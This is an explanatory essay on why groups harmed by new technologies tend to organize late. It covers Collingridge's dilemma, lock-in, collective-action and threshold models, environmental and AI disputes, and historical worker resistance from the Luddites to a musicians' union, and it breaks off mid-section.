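# When affected groups mobilize against a new technology, and why they are often too late

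## What counts as organizing against a technology, and when is it too late?

Opposition to a new technology occurs when people who expect to lose from it try to stop it or change the terms on which others use it. English textile workers broke machines in the 1810s. Residents fought nuclear plants in the 1970s, European environmental groups fought genetically modified food in the 1990s, and Hollywood writers struck partly over generative AI in 2023. These people had little in common except that a technology threatened their income, safety, property or standing. People in that position form an affected constituency, whether or not they have organized.

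A group can act after a decision and still get much of what it wanted. Yet a common view, based on a well-known theory, holds that affected groups usually act too late, after someone has already built the plant or sold the product. Testing this view requires defining "organizing" and "late" carefully.

### Opinion, individual action and mobilization

Mobilization is organized political action by a group, such as a strike, a lawsuit, a protest, a lobbying campaign or a drive to win votes. It excludes opinions, such as distrust of genetically modified food reported in a poll, and individual acts, such as one shopper's decision to stop buying that food. If enough shoppers make the same decision separately, supermarkets can notice the drop in sales, but nobody can bargain on the shoppers' behalf.

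Far more people hold an opinion than mobilize. Klandermans and Oegema studied the Dutch peace movement and found four reasons people might stay away from a mass demonstration. They might not sympathize with the movement, might not have been recruited, might lack the motivation to go, or might be prevented from going. Only the first is disagreement, so a small turnout is weak evidence that people are content. Campaigns also face a collective action problem, in which too few people contribute because each member of the group gains whether or not they do.

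When people mobilize, they mostly use ordinary political tools. *Environmental conflicts and defenders* (Scheidel, Del Bene and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 2,743 conflicts over mines, dams, power plants and similar projects, using the Environmental Justice Atlas database. Opponents used formal petitions in 58 percent of cases, street protests in 56 percent and lawsuits in almost half, and they damaged property in 7 percent.

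### Stages and decision points

A technology passes through rough stages separated by decision points, which are choices made on a specific date that are hard to reverse. The stages can overlap, and software may skip the approval stage.

| Stage | A typical decision point | What makes reversal costly afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | A funder or company backs a project | Little beyond the research budget |
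| Approval or siting | A regulator grants a permit or market approval | Contracts and construction |
| First sale | A company releases the product | Customers and revenue |
| Wide adoption | Employers, schools and suppliers commit to it | Skills, habits and matching equipment |
| Lock-in | A legislature orders a phase-out, if anyone does | Everything that now depends on it |

Decisions about a single project can be years apart, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) illustrates. In January 1956 a company applied to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that licensed reactors, issued a provisional construction permit on August 4 without holding public hearings. Three labor unions asked to intervene on August 31. The commission heard them at length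 but kept the permit in force. An appeals court sided with the unions, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision. The justices reasoned that Congress had set up a step-by-step procedure in which the company would get a permit, build the reactor and only then apply for a license to operate it. The commission could wait until that last step to make its definitive safety finding.

The unions were 27 days late for the permit and years early for the license. Whether the license was still a real choice by then is another matter, since a permit changes what comes after it. (Some permits also shield a project from rules that a government adopts later, which matters for data centers.)

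### Collingridge's dilemma

The standard explanation for why groups don't object at the earliest decision point comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. He argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025), and that once the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow.

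Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's own example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted smog or the trouble with leaded gasoline. Decades later everyone could see the harm, but other technologies had grown up around the car and would have had to change with it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that change also becomes politically harder because groups with an interest in a technology's survival gather around it as it spreads.

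Collingridge's dilemma concerns society's control of technology in general. It is harder for affected groups, because they often learn that they are losing from the same evidence that would justify a rule. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies the dilemma to generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

Croy objects to the dilemma on the grounds that foresight comes in degrees. Nobody in 1990 could predict every effect of the electric car, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that history refutes the extreme version of the dilemma, in which control always fails. New machines often cause harm in familiar ways, such as smoke from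 burning fuel, which regulators can anticipate. Even the car is evidence against the extreme version. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road, but when it was far too late to prevent the car, they could still make manufacturers reduce its pollution.

Collingridge did not think the problem was hopeless, and he proposed remedies. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that many writers cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of his work. He advised governments and companies to prefer decisions they can correct quickly and cheaply, and to keep several technical options open. Many small units, for instance, leave more room to change course than a few very large ones. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that early on nobody knows enough about future mistakes to decide how much flexibility to pay for.

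### Lock-in

The second half of the dilemma rests on lock-in, which occurs when sunk investment, habits and the interests of those who depend on a technology make it hard to remove. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David made famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985).

In David's account, the QWERTY layout grew out of an inventor's attempts in the late 1860s and early 1870s to stop the type bars of an early typewriter from jamming. At the start of the 1880s Americans owned perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival makers sold other layouts. Teachers then developed touch typing on QWERTY keyboards, which made it important for typists' skills to match the machines in offices. The more people used QWERTY, the cheaper it became for the next office or typist to choose it. Manufacturers could easily switch layouts, but typists who had learned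 one could not. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as better machines were removing the mechanical reason for it.

Puffert's *Path dependence* reproduces a numerical example of the general mechanism by the economist W. Brian Arthur. Suppose some buyers prefer technique A and others prefer technique B, and each group values its favorite at 10 and the other at 8. Every ten earlier adoptions of a technique add 1 to its value for everybody. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, even the buyers who prefer B do better with A, and everyone chooses it after that. Which technique gets that lead may depend on who happened to buy first.

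Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) disputed the facts of the QWERTY story in *The Fable of the Keys*, finding virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival, the Dvorak keyboard. The experiments favoring Dvorak were dubious, and the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cited put its advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, judges the layout an efficient adaptation to its users' needs. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that people who have foresight and can coordinate will not stay stuck with a bad standard when fixing it is worthwhile. Puffert answers that buyers of new products usually lack that foresight, and notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's claim about who taught typing. David later replied, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*,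 that the critics had misread what path dependence implies for policy.

The critics probably have the stronger argument about Dvorak, but that matters less here because their argument is about whether the market chose inefficiently. Lock-in can be efficient overall and still leave one group worse off. That group faces a harder fight if switching would cost society as a whole more than it is worth.

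### A worked example

Lock-in does not require a whole industry. Half a building will do. Suppose a plant costs 100 to build, is worth 120 to its owners once finished, and does 30 of harm to its neighbors. Before construction, the total for everyone is

120 − 100 − 30 = −10

so the neighbors' objection should win. Now suppose that the owners have spent 60 and cannot get it back. Only 40 of cost remains, and finishing the plant yields

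120 − 40 − 30 = +50

The neighbors' objection is the same and just as true, but it is no longer enough to stop the project. It stops being enough much earlier than that. After the owners have spent an amount *s*, finishing yields *s* − 10, so finishing is better than stopping once they have spent more than a tenth of the budget.

The owners' stake also grows. At the start they stand to gain 20 from the plant, less than the 30 the neighbors stand to lose. Once 60 has been spent, cancellation would cost the owners 80, so they have reason to fight four times as hard. A developer who expects opposition therefore has a motive to start construction early. The example assumes that the money spent can't be recovered. If the owners could resell the site and equipment, their stake would overtake the neighbors' later.

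Lawmakers and judges have recognized that early approval can make a project harder to stop later. The dissent in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* quotes Senator Hubert Humphrey, who had proposed an amendment to bar construction before a reactor was licensed. Humphrey warned that once a company had sunk its capital into a reactor, the commission would come under "considerable pressure, and justifiably so" to let it run. The commission answered that the company had known the permit was provisional "since before the first shovel of dirt was moved". A federal appeals court made a similar point to Humphrey's in *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), holding that approving a project without a proper environmental review can itself do irreparable harm, because approval makes the project harder to stop.

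### Too late for what?

Whether a group has acted too late depends on what it demands. It can demand prevention, meaning that nobody uses the technology, or terms, meaning that people use it only under certain conditions or with compensation. In the example of the half-built plant, suppose that a filter costing 10 would cut the neighbors' harm from 30 to 5. Finishing the plant with the filter would yield 120 − 40 − 10 − 5 = 65, compared with 50 without it. The neighbors can therefore still win the argument for the filter, even though it is too late to win the one for stopping the plant.

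The D.C. Circuit drew much the same line in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a case about nuclear plants that the commission had approved without a full environmental review. The judges wrote that reversing the whole decision to build might by then be difficult, since the builders could already have committed substantial resources. But the commission could not wait until construction was over to consider the environment, and had to look at changes while builders could still make them at relatively small expense. The deadline for influencing a technology's terms therefore falls later than the deadline for preventing it.

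Groups can also influence the terms on which a technology is used beyond a single site. Smith (2006), in *Environmentalism and technology*, points out that environmental groups change the criteria companies and regulators use to judge a technology, and sometimes promote a rival technology, as Greenpeace did with a cleaner refrigerator.

To compare cases as different as looms and data centers, the same outcomes need scoring each time:

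- stopped: the project or product does not go ahead, or its makers withdraw it;
- delayed: it goes ahead later, for example after a moratorium (a temporary legal halt on approving or building something);
- changed terms: it goes ahead with a different design, location or set of rules;
- compensation: the losers receive money or something equivalent;
- nothing.

One campaign can count as a success on more than one measure, but that does not show that it caused the outcome. Owners sometimes cancel a plant mainly because demand for its product has collapsed, even when people are protesting against it.

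The best large-scale evidence on timing is the study by Scheidel and colleagues. When people mobilized before a project began, its backers canceled it in 17 percent of cases, about twice the rate when people mobilized during the project or after feeling its effects. The rate was 27 percent in the 101 cases where opponents combined early action with lawsuits, formal objections to the environmental assessment and at least ten forms of protest. Across all the conflicts, 11 percent ended in cancellation and 10 percent brought a negotiated alternative, such as a new pipeline route.

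Opponents who acted early were more likely to stop a project, though they still usually failed. The researchers note that groups that move early also tend to be better informed and better connected, which may explain part of the difference. They also warn that their sample is not representative. These were also fights over individual sites, and canceling a mine at one site does not stop mining elsewhere.

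### The cases that leave no record

Another limit of the atlas, shared by most histories of protest, is that it records only conflicts. It leaves out towns that accepted a power plant without objecting and plants whose developers gave up before anyone protested.

Few researchers have started from proposed projects rather than from known opposition movements. *To Act or Not to Act* examines 20 communities that faced controversial proposals for large energy projects, and finds that movements emerged in only 10. Boudet and McAdam (2012), in *Putting Social Movements in Their Place*, also followed 20 communities facing risky energy projects and describe the overall level of opposition as very low. They argue that scholars who choose successful struggles to study exaggerate how common movements are and how much they matter.

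Leaving out the silent towns makes organizing look more common than it is. Leaving out the projects that developers dropped quietly hides some of the easiest wins, including cases where a company only expected trouble and went elsewhere. Famous protests also tend to be long, and a fight can last for years only if the project survives its early stages. A collection of famous protests will therefore probably include too many late fights and too few early wins.

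## Which groups organize, and why do most people who stand to lose wait?

Some residents of the towns that accepted a controversial energy project without a fight may have welcomed it. Others may have disliked it but had good reasons not to act. Economists and sociologists have proposed several such reasons, which lead to different predictions about who will act first and whether everyone else will act late or never.

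### What one contribution is worth

Many scholars once assumed that people with a common interest would pursue it together, much as individuals pursue their own interests. Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that this does not follow, because large groups face a collective action problem. One person's contribution makes no noticeable difference, so a rational, self-interested member keeps the money and hopes others will pay. He argued that this holds even when everyone agrees on the goal and how to reach it.

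Suppose that 10,000 illustrators each stand to lose $2,000 from a new technology, or $20 million in all. A campaign costing $1 million would raise their chance of preventing the loss by 20 percentage points. For the group as a whole this is a bargain:

0.20 × $20,000,000 = $4,000,000

If everybody paid an equal share, each illustrator would give $100 and gain $400 in expectation. But an illustrator who decides alone whether to give $100 is paying for only a ten-thousandth of the campaign. If the chance of success rises in step with spending, the gift adds 0.002 percentage points, and its value to the giver is

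0.00002 × $2,000 = $0.04

Now suppose a single firm stands to lose $10 million, half as much as the illustrators. Paying for the whole campaign is worth 0.20 × $10 million = $2 million to the firm, twice what it costs. The firm can act at once without persuading anyone else to join, as can any firm that stands to lose more than $5 million.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to pay the whole cost alone, as the firm does. He called it "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. Groups in between are small enough for members to notice each other's behavior, and they may or may not manage to act. Size also makes it harder to find members and get them to agree, and a group has to do much of that work before it wins anything. In one index of American lobbies, 825 of 1,247 organizations represented business, and Olson attributed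 much of this to the small number of firms in many industries. He placed migrant farm laborers, white-collar workers, taxpayers and consumers at the other extreme, among the groups that "suffer in silence". His theory predicts that such groups won't organize at all, even late, unless something changes the incentives of individual members.

His list of interests without an effective lobby included peace, but within a few years of the book's publication huge crowds were marching against the Vietnam War. He had partly allowed for this, since the theory was mainly about organizations with economic aims and he thought psychology explained mass movements better. He also accepted that people ignore very small burdens, which is why many will vote for a party but never give it money. Signing a petition takes a minute, while a strike can cost weeks of pay. The theory is therefore a better guide to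 who will pay for a long campaign than to who will turn up for a march.

### Concentrated and diffuse losses

A group's prospects also depend on who is on the other side. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and their benefits fall heavily on a few people or thinly on many. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, lists the four kinds of politics that Wilson expected to result:

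| | Benefits fall on a few | Benefits spread over many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Costs spread over many** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

A permit for a plant beside a village belongs in the top left cell because the developer gains a lot, the neighbors lose a lot, and both have reason to organize. Permission to sell a product that slightly raises a small risk for every consumer belongs in the bottom left cell, where the seller may face almost no organized opposition.

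A rule against the same product moves the dispute to the top right, because the seller bears the cost and the benefit is spread thinly over consumers. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics because it usually takes an enterprising campaigner, journalist or legislator to act on the consumers' behalf. People with diffuse losses may therefore depend on someone who doesn't share those losses to get them a hearing.

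The grid is now a standard teaching tool in political science, as The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012) notes, but it assumes that people can tell where costs and benefits will fall. DeLong repeats an objection from another reviewer, Peter Schuck, who asked what happens in the common situation where nobody knows. New technologies often create this uncertainty.

### Not knowing who will lose

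Suppose that everyone knows a technology will cost 60 of 100 workers 1 each and bring the other 40 a gain of 2 each, but no worker knows which group they will be in. Each worker expects

0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.2

so nobody who judges by the average outcome objects. Later the workers find out who has lost, and 60 of them object. They have learned nothing new about the technology's total effects.

These workers foresee the harm perfectly, unlike the people in Collingridge's dilemma, but they still wait because each has a fair chance of benefiting.

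The reasoning comes from Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, although their own model mainly explains the opposite outcome. They wanted to know why governments so often fail to adopt reforms, such as lower tariffs, that would leave most people better off. In their main example, scaled to 100 workers, 40 already work in an industry that the reform will help. The other 60 work in an industry that it will hurt, but 20 of them will end up moving and gaining too. Winners gain 0.2 and losers lose 0.2, so 60 people would gain and only 40 would lose. But each of the 60 workers in the threatened industry sees one chance in three of winning:

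⅓ × 0.2 − ⅔ × 0.2 = −0.067

All 60 vote no, and the reform fails even though a majority would have been glad of it.

Uncertainty can therefore produce silence or opposition, depending on the odds and the stakes. In the earlier example, cutting the winners' gain from 2 to 1 changes the expected result from +0.2 to −0.2. All 100 workers then object in advance, including the 40 who would have gained. Risk-averse workers will object even with the original numbers if they weigh a loss more than a third more heavily than an equal gain. Because workers' reactions depend partly on what they believe about their own chances, surveys of those exposed to AI are useful evidence.

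Uncertainty can mislead voters in both directions, but Fernandez and Rodrik argue that it still favors the status quo. Voters who adopt a reform that hurts most of them find out who has lost and can repeal it at a second vote, but if they reject a reform that would have helped them, they learn nothing and go on rejecting it. This would account for trade reform in South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments imposed it against the wishes of businesses, which later became its firmest defenders.

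The second vote is the part of the model that fits technology worst. Employers and customers adopt most technologies without any vote, and by the time the losers know who they are, lock-in may have made removal expensive. Suppose removing the technology would cost each of the 100 workers 1.2. Even the 60 losers, who each lose 1 from the technology, would then be better off keeping it.

Some potential opponents also change sides. In his comment on the article, *Resistance to Reform* (2004), Antonio Ciccone points out that a reform gives people a reason to move into the activities it rewards. Those who have moved will vote to keep the reform, even if they would have rejected it had they known in advance how they would fare. Similarly, workers who have spent a year learning a new tool have something to lose if it goes away.

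### Waiting for others to go first

People who know they will lose, and are willing to act, may still wait to see how many others join. An employer can punish one striker more easily than a thousand. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the share of a group they would have to see join before joining themselves. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. He expected teachers without tenure, for example, to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it.

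His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, whose thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0, who will riot even if nobody else does, breaks a window, and the person with a threshold of 1 joins in. That makes two rioters, enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person breaks a window, nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter.

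The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or less, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the crowd stops growing once F(r) = r. In the first crowd this happens only when everybody has joined. In the second it happens at 1 percent.

Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would report the first event as a crowd of radicals rioting and the second as a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens, although the two crowds are almost identical. Likewise, a workplace or town where nobody has organized may differ from one where people have only in lacking someone prepared to be second. The model also suggests that action may come suddenly, after a change as small as one respected colleague speaking out. It is less useful for predicting when people will act, since researchers can rarely measure their thresholds beforehand.

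People may hold back because they fear acting alone or because they hope others will pay, and a remedy for one may not work on the other. A strike vote helps with the fear, because workers can agree to walk out only if enough of them vote for it. Olson considered a similar scheme for funding a campaign, in which members pledge money on condition that nearly everyone else does. He concluded that it would fail, because each member would still do best by not pledging while the others did. If the scheme required every member to pledge, any one member could hold out for a bribe.

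### Resources and standing organizations

The resource mobilization approach, which McCarthy and Zald helped to found, assumes that discontent is always plentiful, but that discontented people don't always have the money, time and organization to act. On this view, the groups that act are those with the means to do so, who may not be those with the most to lose. Earlier research, according to their *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977), assumed instead that social movements grow and shrink with people's frustrations.

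Olson had already argued that to obtain such means, a large organization needs what he called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person joins. Lobbying provides none, because its benefits reach members and nonmembers alike. He argued that big lobbies are therefore by-products of organizations that people join for other reasons. American doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journal and for help in defending malpractice suits. College professors had no comparable lobby, probably because separate learned societies published their journals and ran their conferences. Labor unions grew strong by bargaining with employers, who could make membership a condition of the job, and only later became a major force in politics.

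A similar arrangement would pay for the illustrators' campaign. Suppose an association offers each of them legal cover that is worth $150 a year, costs $40 to provide and sells for $140. Each illustrator gains $10 by joining, and the association makes $100 per member. With 10,000 members, it has the $1 million for the campaign without anyone having to donate out of solidarity.

Standing organizations, which exist before a technology arrives, can also act sooner. They have already done the work of organizing, as Olson noted of any group that formed for another purpose. They have members they can contact, and often staff who read official notices. The unions that challenged the Lake Erie reactor did so within a month of the permit, time that residents without an organization might have spent finding one another.

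But a standing organization acts for its members, and the technology may hurt other people. An employees' union may have no reason to fight for freelancers who lose work to a machine, or for young people who can no longer get hired. Selective incentives such as insurance can also weaken the link between leaders and members, because people who stay for the benefits will put up with politics they dislike. A union in the industry is therefore a promising sign of early action only if the technology threatens the union's own members.

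### Sudden harm and someone to blame

Resource mobilization theory gives grievances little role in explaining protest, and the sociologist Edward Walsh thought it went too far. Studying the communities around the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he introduced the term "suddenly imposed grievances" for harms that arrive in a dramatic, unexpected event instead of building up gradually. A related idea, associated with the sociologist James Jasper, is the moral shock, an event or piece of news so outrageous that it inclines people toward politics even if they know no activists. Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988), in *Differential Paths to Political Activism*, found two separate paths into protest among the members of four groups formed after the Three Mile Island accident.

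Trigger events, such as accidents, announcements and scandals, can remove several obstacles at once. When a company announces that it will close a particular office, the people there learn that they are the losers, which settles the uncertainty in the 60-worker example. They also all hear the news at about the same time, so each person has reason to think that others are angry too.

Whether people organize depends on blame as well as surprise. A drought and a chemical leak may ruin the same number of farms, but people tend to think experts understand technological hazards and could have controlled them. That gives them someone to accuse and a reason to think protest might help. An illustrator who loses clients one by one as they start using the same new software has no obvious culprit and no particular day when the harm began.

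Such accidents usually come too late for the people nearest to them, because the plant is already built, but they may come in time for a town where a company has only proposed a reactor. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, used reactions in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster to examine how far sudden grievances explain protest. Comparing four countries after the same disaster helps separate the effect of the shock from the effect of each country's politics.

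### Openings in the political system

The political opportunity structure is the set of features that make a political system open or closed to challengers, and able or unable to carry out policy. Kriesi's *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements* traces the term to the political scientist Peter Eisinger in 1973 and takes the distinction between openness and capacity from Herbert Kitschelt's study of antinuclear movements. Challengers have to treat these features as fixed in the short run. They have more access where regions hold real power, courts and legislatures can check the executive, government agencies are poorly coordinated, or citizens can force a referendum.

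The same features make it hard for a government to act. Kriesi therefore expects challengers in open but weak states to block something new more easily than they win a new policy. In such a state, groups that want to prevent a technology should do better than groups that want conditions on its use, at least if those conditions require a new law and an agency able to enforce it.

He also points out that challengers consider what will happen if they do nothing. A government that favors reform may give them what they want even if they don't organize. Some people wait because they reasonably expect officials to deal with the problem.

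### A first check against disputes over AI

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) offers a first check on who acts and when, based on 43 cases in which people made explicit demands of those who build, use or govern AI systems. In these cases, affected individuals usually acted after they had lost something. An Air Canada passenger complained after the airline's chatbot gave misleading information, and disabled people in Arkansas sued after an algorithm cut their hours of home care. Public-interest groups acted on others' behalf when losses were spread across many people or legally unclear. Unions, professional associations and groups of employees sometimes acted before any immediate harm, as when Google employees organized in 2021 against Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government.

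This roughly fits the theories of standing organizations, but there are other explanations. Courts and complaint procedures generally require a person to have suffered some harm, so individuals who use them will appear in the record to have acted late. The Google employees objected on ethical grounds to what their employer was selling and were not protecting their own jobs, so their protest is weak evidence of whether workers organize early when a technology threatens their pay.

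The cases also can't show how common any of this is. Pi and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "strike", which returned 296 results. They added cases from two earlier academic studies and the news, and had 87 candidates after removing duplicates. They kept only disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of identifiable institutions, and stopped collecting when further cases revealed nothing new about the actors, tactics or outcomes.

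That is a sensible way to catalog the forms a dispute can take, but it makes the number of unions among the 43 cases depend on where the researchers looked and when they stopped. Like the atlas of environmental conflicts, the collection also leaves out people who never complained. The study therefore shows that some unions and professional bodies act in advance, but not that they are more likely to do so than individuals.

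The outcomes suggest that groups find it harder to win when they act before the harm occurs. Four disputes, over Stanford University's algorithm for allocating Covid vaccines, the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020, and two chatbots, ended within the year they began. In all four, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a particular institution, and that institution had an alternative it could easily adopt. Three others stalled despite coalitions and publicity: the challenge to a surveillance system on the São Paulo metro, the Nimbus protest, and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Most of the harm in those cases had not yet happened, so the challengers had trouble proving their case.

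The three stalled campaigns also threatened something their opponents badly wanted to keep, such as a binding contract. Since all three faced this obstacle as well as a lack of visible harm, nobody can tell from them how much the lack of visible harm mattered. Early opponents did worse in these cases, whereas Scheidel and colleagues found that they did better in environmental conflicts. One possible reason is that opponents of a proposed mine can point to the damage at existing mines, while the first people to oppose a new use of AI may have no earlier damage to point to.

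Even people who have clearly lost may be unable to show why. When Idaho cut some disabled residents' Medicaid support, the state claimed that the formula behind the cuts was a trade secret. The residents argued instead that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the decision, and in 2017 they won a settlement requiring Idaho to replace the formula. By 2026, fourteen years into the dispute, the state had still not fully put the replacement in place.

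### Predictors for the later cases

A case could contradict each mechanism's prediction, but the predictors often occur together, since workers with a lot to lose are also more likely to have a union. The most informative cases are therefore those with one predictor but not another, such as when people with no organization stand to lose a lot.

| Predictor | Expected pattern | What would count against it |
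| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of each member's loss compared with the cost of a campaign | Firms and small groups with large losses act first | A large group with small individual losses pays for a long campaign |
| A standing organization whose members are at risk | It acts before the harm, or soon after the decision | New groups act just as early, or the organization stays quiet |
| Losers who can identify themselves in advance | They object before the decision point | People object early without knowing whether they will lose, or known losers wait |
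| Visible first movers | Participation jumps soon after a few people act | Participation grows steadily whatever others do |
| A trigger event with someone to blame | People without an organization mobilize soon afterward | A similar shock produces no response, or protest comes first |
| A hearing, court or vote open to challengers before the decision point | Groups act earlier, and block more than they reform | Groups in closed systems act just as early |

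## What did earlier workers gain by resisting machines?

Workers whose pay depends on a task that a machine can do have more reason to organize than most people who stand to lose from a technology. Each has a lot to lose, they usually know they are at risk, and many already belong to a union. Over two centuries, such workers in England and the United States tried riots, advertising, strikes and bargaining. They almost never kept a machine out permanently, but some of them won good terms for accepting it.

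| Who acted | Existing organization | How far the machine had spread | Main demand | What they got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luddites, 1811–16 | Craft societies and weavers' committees | From long established (stocking frames) to newly profitable (power looms) | Old piece rates, or removal of the machines | Brief pay agreements, some local delay |
| Swing rioters, 1830–32 | None | Spreading quickly for about 20 years | No threshing machines, higher wages | Brief wage gains, probably a long delay |
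| Theater musicians, 1927–37 | National union | Most theaters within a few years | Live orchestras | A few weeks' pay in some cities |
| Recording musicians, 1942–44 | The same union | Records in homes, jukeboxes and radio stations | Payment for each record | A fund financed by royalties |
| West Coast dockworkers, 1960 | Coastwide union | Bulk handling common, containers new | Job security and a share of the savings | Both, for fully registered men |
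| New York printers, 1974 | Citywide craft union | Computer typesetting common at other papers | Jobs for existing members | Guarantees until retirement |

### The Luddites' three disputes

The Luddites named themselves after an invented leader, Ned Ludd, and came from three trades with different complaints. Randall (2006) recounts in *'Engines of Mischief'* that the Nottinghamshire men who knitted stockings on rented frames objected to falling piece rates and to cheap stockings cut from flat cloth. The wide frames that produced this cloth had long made other goods without dispute. After knitters broke some fifty frames in March 1811, a meeting of employers recommended a return to the old prices. The agreement held for the summer, then collapsed as trade worsened. Employers made new promises that winter, but many ignored these promises and nobody could enforce them.

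In *The machine breakers*, Hobsbawm (1952) called machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered villages and had no strike funds, so breaking frames was one of the few ways they could be sure of stopping production.

The croppers of Yorkshire, who finished woolen cloth with hand shears, did want to get rid of a machine, and they started early. Their union was among the strongest in provincial England, and they fought for years over the laws that restricted an older finishing machine, until Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. Fear of the croppers also slowed the spread of the newer shearing frame. When they began breaking machines with hammers in February 1812, they had already lost the decision in Parliament that might have protected them.

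Within about six weeks, most small workshops had taken down their shearing frames or had them destroyed by the Luddites. Large mills were harder to stop. Soldiers and the owner of Rawfolds mill beat off an attack in April, and hand finishers could not match the costs of such mills while they kept running. In Lancashire, weavers tried to negotiate limits on power looms just as the looms were becoming profitable. When employers refused, crowds burned down a mill that held about 170 looms and frightened another firm into stopping its own, but they won no general concession.

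Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government had perhaps 35,000 soldiers and militiamen available against the Luddites. The knitters' lawful campaign also failed. They collected more than 10,000 signatures within days for a bill to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected it.

Hobsbawm argues that opposition to machines tended to come late because employers usually installed them in good times, when displaced workers could find other jobs. By the time a slump came, employers had trained new people to run the machines, and the original workers could no longer stop production by refusing to work.

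### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm laborers had no unions comparable to the croppers'. They earned up to half their winter income by threshing grain by hand, and a horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. Starting in Kent in August 1830, laborers acting in the name of an imaginary Captain Swing smashed machines, burned farm property and attacked local officials in more than 3,000 incidents.

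Historians also blame the riots on a poor harvest, strains on poor relief and news of revolution in France. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested how much the machines mattered. They searched 60 regional newspapers for farm sales and manufacturers' notices that mentioned a threshing machine, and added machines listed in agricultural surveys. They then compared the results with riot records for 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without.

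That gap alone does not prove that machines caused riots. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, for example, which would make the effect look too small. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as what economists call an instrument, meaning something that changed how many machines farmers bought but had no other effect on rioting. Early machines paid only for wheat, and wheat was hard to grow on England's heavy clay. Holding population density, region and several other things constant, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.033 fewer recorded machines than one with none, and 0.214 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, each machine caused about

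0.214 ÷ 0.033 ≈ 6.5 riots

In support of that assumption, they found that parishes with heavy soil had seen no less unrest before 1830 than other parishes, and had similar population densities and spending on the poor.

The case that machines caused riots is convincing, but the estimate of 6.5 riots per machine is too high to take literally. The parishes had about 600 recorded machines, which would imply 3,900 riots, more than all the riots in the data. The most likely explanation is that the newspapers and surveys missed most machines, so each recorded one stands for several. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had an advertised machine.

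Two other results concern who organizes. Riots were more common near the village where the first one broke out, as Granovetter's threshold model would predict. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where laborers could more easily look for other work.

The courts passed 252 death sentences, and the laborers soon lost the wage increases they had won. Yet Hobsbawm judged their machine-breaking the most effective of all, because threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". In *Rage against the machines* (2018), an earlier summary of their research, Caprettini and Voth reported that farmers in riot areas later avoided several kinds of new machinery. They did not repeat this finding in the conclusions of their 2020 article, so the evidence that the riots delayed mechanization for long is weaker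 than the evidence that machines caused the riots.

Some farmers hadn't much wanted the machines. A magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire reported that farmers were putting their machines in the open for the crowd to destroy. Hobsbawm admitted that he could not separate what the rioters achieved from what employers who were reluctant to use the machines were glad to concede. Threats can probably delay a machine longer when its owner gains little from it.

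### Two campaigns by the same musicians' union

Sound film let theater owners save a great deal of money on musicians. In 1926 about 22,000 musicians played in American movie theaters, roughly a fifth of the American Federation of Musicians' members, according to Allegro's *Music History* (2010). A sound system cost $9,000 to $15,000, while a 15-piece orchestra could cost almost $50,000 a year. A theater that fired such an orchestra could recover the cost of even a $15,000 system in less than four months.

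Musicians in St. Louis struck twice in 1927 and won seven weeks' full pay without having to play. Strikes in other cities the next year did not stop the layoffs, and within two years most theater musicians had lost their jobs.

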